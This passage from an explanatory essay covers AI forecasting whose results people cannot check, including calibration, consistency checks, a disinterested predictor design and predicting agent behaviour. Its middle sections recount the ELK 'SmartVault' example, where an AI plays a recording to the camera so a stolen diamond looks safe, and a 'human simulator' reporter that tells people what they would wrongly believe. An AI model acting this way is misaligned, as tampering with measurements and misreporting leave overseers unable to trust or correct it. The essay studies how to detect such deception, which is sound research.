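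Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast than *Freeciv*, but that the gaps between the three kinds of forecast may be similar in both. Some evidence suggests that weaknesses carry over. In long-range *Freeciv* forecasts, the models gave results only a 25% chance of exceeding a certain level, but results exceeded it 56% of the time. In forecasts of historical American measles outbreaks 20 weeks ahead, the figure was 82%. This evidence covers only plain forecasts, not the other two kinds. The game's computer players follow fixed rules and have no secret grudges, so an AI that separates cause from coincidence in *Freeciv* could still fail to do so with a real government.

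### What people learn by making a forecast

Harford has a different worry, which would remain even if the AI's forecasts were perfect. He thinks making a forecast is often as valuable as having one. He compares getting a forecast from an AI to asking a language model to write an essay. The essay may be excellent, but the person who requested it has missed the thinking that goes into drafting. Similarly, an official who receives a 35% forecast by email misses the structured thinking about possible futures that experts and decision-makers do together in a good scenario-planning exercise.

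Harford cites a finding by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He suggests this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. Less polarisation is a benefit, but it doesn't show that people who make forecasts go on to choose better policies. Making a plain forecast may also not teach anyone what would change the outcome. A team could estimate a 35% chance of a recession by counting how often recessions have followed past elections, without discussing any policy.

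Forecasting is more likely to help decision-makers if they forecast the result of each option and explain why the forecasts differ. For example, officials who put the chance of a recession at 25% under one budget and 35% under another have to explain how the first budget would reduce the risk. Colleagues can then challenge that explanation, and the group may discover a common cause it had overlooked.

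De Neufville is more hopeful about leaving the study of alternatives to AI, because bringing people together to study every one is often too slow and expensive. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, by Alexander's estimate, while an AI system can answer dozens of follow-up questions in an afternoon. An official who asks those questions may learn much of what a planning exercise would have taught. To avoid relying too much on the AI, officials could write down their own forecasts for each option before reading its forecasts.

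## AI advice whose results humans cannot check

The funders who received a 7% forecast about respiratory infections won't learn until 2040 whether the rate has halved, but they have to decide what to fund long before then. They can look at the forecasting system's record on questions that people have already checked. How much they can rely on that record depends on why nobody can check the new answer.

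### What a good record supports

Sometimes the result comes too late for people to check the advice before acting on it. If a system's forecasts for the next few months have been well calibrated, that record supports its forecast for 2040 if both kinds of question require the same skills. But if the system did well by copying human forecasts, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns it might, its record is weak evidence that it can answer a question nobody else has studied.

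Late results may become a more common problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Governments would then face decisions that are hard to reverse, with too little time to learn by trial and error.

Other predictions are about actions that nobody takes. Suppose an AI system gives every patient a 90% chance of surviving an operation, and surgeons operate only on patients who seem strong. If 90% of those patients survive, the system's predictions match every result that can be observed, even if only 60% of frail patients would survive. These results are evidence that the system is accurate for the kind of patients surgeons already choose, but not for frail patients.

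A plan can also be too complex for anyone to follow, for example if it makes thousands of small adjustments to a power grid. Engineers can still see whether the power stays on, and a long run of successes is a good reason to approve more plans of the same kind. But those successes can't rule out rare disasters. After 1,000 plans without a blackout, the true blackout rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The successes are also weak evidence about new kinds of plans, whose steps engineers would most want to read.

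Finally, a measurement can look good while the real result is bad. In that case, calibration shows only that the system predicts the measurement well. An AI system that searches for plans with good measurements may find one that improves the measurement without improving the real result.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this last problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people, then carries it out.

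Some sequences stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. For example, suppose the system can choose between 1,000 sequences. With 990 of them, the diamond is safe and the camera has a 98% chance of showing it. The other ten play a recording to the camera, which gives it a 99.9% chance of showing the diamond even though the diamond is gone. All of these forecasts are correct, but a system that picks the sequence most likely to show a diamond on camera will play the recording every time.

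The predictor had to use information about the recording to forecast the video correctly. In that sense it has information about the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report this kind of information.

To veto a plan, the vault's owner needs only a truthful answer about whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone who hears "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

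### Two reporters with the same training score

To get such answers, developers could train a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They want a *direct translator*, which translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

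The table compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond there?"

| What happened | Can people tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple plan protected the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it after crude tampering | Yes | No | No |
| A complex plan protected it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it after subtle tampering | No | No | Yes |

Developers can train the reporter only on cases like the first two rows, where people are sure of the right answer. Both reporters get perfect scores on these, so more cases of the same kind would not distinguish them. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

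### Attempts to separate the reporters

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get more informative training data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result truthfully. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a human could invent. The second reporter could still answer wrongly if the AI system later used a trick that relies on physics nobody understands.

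AI assistants could also help people understand more, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if such methods work well, training a network to predict something may take much less computing power than training one to explain it to people. The predictor could then use facts that no practical assistant could teach to the people who label the data.

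These objections come from a deliberately strict method that rejects a training strategy if anyone can describe a plausible case where it fails, so they don't show that a strategy would usually fail. A direct translator might be the easier reporter to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, citing experiments in which neural networks learned simple rules first. But nobody has shown that the direct translator would be the simpler of the two reporters.

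One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters that are sensitive to the real world. Two situations can produce identical video even though the diamond is in place in only one of them. The human simulator must answer the same way in both, while the direct translator can answer differently. But a reporter might also earn this reward by varying its answers with something irrelevant that the camera doesn't show, such as the weather outside.

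There is evidence that language models contain knowledge they don't always express. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and others in which researchers could predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. But researchers can confirm such results only on statements they can check themselves, so they do not show what happens in the table's last row.

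Harris and colleagues suggest telling the model, during training, how reliable its evaluator is. They trained a small language model to judge simple sums, and sometimes rewarded it for agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they told the model that its evaluator could not be swayed at all, a setting it had never seen. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these statements. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. The result shows that a model can sometimes generalise to a stricter evaluator than it trained with. Because anyone can check a sum, the experiment leaves open whether the same would happen with facts that no evaluator could check.

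### Catching contradictions

People who can't check an answer can still check whether it is consistent with the system's other answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure would prove that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

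A system can be superhuman on average and still make errors that a beginner could spot. Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who should win. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

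*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction between forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose an AI system forecasts a 50% chance that the challenger wins an election, a 40% chance of a recession if the challenger wins, and a 30% chance of both. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

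A trader who can bet at these odds makes three bets:

- sell, for 30 cents, a contract that pays $1 if the challenger wins and a recession follows
- buy, for 40 cents, a contract that pays $1 if a recession follows the challenger's win, with a refund if the challenger loses
- buy, for 20 cents, a contract that pays 40 cents if the challenger wins

| Result | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
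|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger wins, recession | −70¢ | +60¢ | +20¢ | +10¢ |
| Challenger wins, no recession | +30¢ | −40¢ | +20¢ | +10¢ |
| Challenger loses | +30¢ | 0 | −20¢ | +10¢ |

The trader gains 10 cents whatever happens, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Paleka and colleagues use a more elaborate measure, in which prices in an imaginary market move as the trader bets, but it works on the same principle.

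Researchers applied ten kinds of consistency check to language models from 2024. One of the better models, o1-mini, failed more than half of the tests that compared its forecast for an event with its forecast for the opposite. A failure meant a contradiction at least as bad as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election.

More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. Across the models, violations of the rule in the election example correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Other consistency checks were much less informative, and part of the correlation probably arose because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting. Adjusting one model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not reliably make them more accurate.

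Later work has had more success. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast real events reduced its contradictions by 15% on the trader's measure, although its forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that this training did not target consistency. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that answers related questions and then reconciles the reasoning behind the answers, which improved consistency and accuracy.

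Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts for 2028, so that people can compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known. But consistent forecasts can all be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. A human simulator that reasoned carefully from the vault's video could give perfectly consistent but false answers about a diamond that is no longer there.

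Consistent forecasts can also be correct and still mislead someone who has to act, as conditional forecasts can mislead a voter.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another approach is to build a system that has no incentive to mislead people. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out requirements and a mathematical argument for such a system, but have not built it. They call a predictor *disinterested* if its training gives it no incentive to influence events through its predictions. Developers would train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happened after people used its answers. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, is rewarded based on real events, but only when nobody reads its answer.

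The design separates facts from claims to avoid producing a human simulator. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts. Most text enters as a record that somebody said something, for example that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable that the predictor has to estimate to explain why people say what they say. An overseer can then ask whether the diamond is there, rather than what a person would say about it.

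The standard for the predictor's answers is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad set of possible explanations and updating on all the data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor accurate if it meets three targets:

- Its probabilities approach the posterior.
- It doesn't confidently misread the statements people ask about.
- It is *epistemically cautious*, meaning that it is rarely confident when the posterior is not.

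The third target is for the share of questions on which the predictor fails to shrink towards zero as developers use more computing power for training. With a tolerance of 10%, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

People can also convert the probabilities into simple answers. For example, the predictor could output "true" for probabilities above 95%, "false" for those below 5% and "unknown" for the rest. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm by too much.

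The proof of caution assumes that the predictor's probabilities converge to the posterior on the questions people will actually ask. That assumption almost immediately implies that overconfidence becomes rare, so the hard part is showing that a real network would converge. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the data are informative enough, that nobody selected them to mislead, and that words keep their intended meaning when the predictor uses them for hidden facts.

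Even the posterior can be wrong. If nothing in the data suggested that anyone could tamper with the vault's camera, an ideal reasoner might be confident that the diamond was safe when it was not, and a predictor that matched the posterior would still count as accurate and cautious.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't fully solve ELK either. The predictor must express the reasoning behind its answers in ordinary language, and each step must help it predict the data. But its network could still contain information that it can't express in words. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on ELK within a year.

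### Whether honest answers are enough to act on

A doctor who receives an honest estimate that a patient has a 40% risk of death still doesn't know which antibiotic to prescribe. But the design includes causal models, and it requires the predictor to answer questions, written with the "do" operator, about the effects of releasing its own predictions. The guardrail uses these answers to compare releasing a prediction with withholding it. A predictor with this ability might also be able to give the doctor the risk of death under each antibiotic.

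An honest predictor could not supply evidence that is missing from the data. In the example of the blood substance and kidney failure, three causal structures explained the records equally well. Suppose the predictor gives each structure a probability of one third. If doctors filter the substance out of everyone's blood, the kidneys fail in 20% of patients under one structure and 50% under the other two. The predictor should therefore forecast kidney failure in 40% of patients with filtering and 50% without it.

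A doctor who saw only verdicts would get "unknown" both times and have no reason to filter anyone's blood. With the probabilities, the doctor could see that filtering lowers the risk by 10 percentage points on average, which may be worthwhile if it is cheap and safe. The doctor could also learn from the reasons behind the 40% that the true figure is either 20% or 50%, and that trying the filter on some randomly chosen patients would reveal which.

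Withholding an answer can also be risky. A doctor with a dying patient, for example, has to do something even if the AI's answer is "unknown". Bengio and colleagues note that their framework assumes withholding an answer is safe, and that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

### Predicting what the AI system will do

An overseer who can't check an AI system's advice may still want to know whether the system will behave the same way when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much observers can learn about this from its past behaviour. They make the generous assumptions that the system always chooses the action it expects to work best, that observers know what it is trying to achieve, and that the system has correctly learned what each action does in the conditions where observers watched it.

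Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. Among the patients it has seen, 40% do well on A and 60% on B, so it prefers B. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had. Two causal models fit everything that observers have seen:

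| Conditions | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| The patients seen so far, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone takes the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone takes the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The system will keep choosing B if it has learned the first model, but will switch to A if it has learned the second. Its past choices can't show which model it has learned, because both recommended B for every patient so far.

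Among the 40% of patients who already had the new blood pressure, all did well on B and half did well on A, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across the whole group. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would do at that blood pressure, and their results could shift the comparison by up to 60 points in either direction. The system's prediction could therefore be anything from a 40-point advantage for A to an 80-point advantage for B. If only 10% of patients were in this unseen group and B still had its 20-point advantage among the rest, observers could be sure that the system would not choose A.

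Bellot and colleagues prove when observers can rule out an action in this way. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, observers can't rule out any action, however long they have watched the system. Watching it under several deliberately changed conditions narrows the range, so these tests are more useful than watching for longer under the usual conditions. Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. In the medical example, allowing the system's beliefs to be slightly wrong extends it to between a 55-point advantage for A and an 88-point advantage for B.

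Some predictions about a model are easier to learn from data than to make by reading its reasoning. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) studies models that write out long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer, so Levy and colleagues train a second network, a *behaviour forecaster*, that takes a single run of the model as input. One version predicts how often the model would repeat its answer if run again. Another predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt.

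To create the training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version of the prompt with one part removed. They tested the method on two small models, using questions about logic and factual claims for both, and also maths problems for one. The forecasters trained on this data predicted the models' behaviour better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

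Each forecaster starts as a copy of the model it predicts, and adapting it to a new dataset took up to 600 more training steps. An overseer would therefore need new training examples when the system's work changed, much as Bellot and colleagues' results would suggest.

Removing part of a prompt is an intervention, so a forecast of how the AI system's answer will then change is causal, but it predicts the effect on the answer, not on the patient. It can still help an overseer decide which inputs to check first. A forecast that the model will repeat its answer is less reassuring, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.
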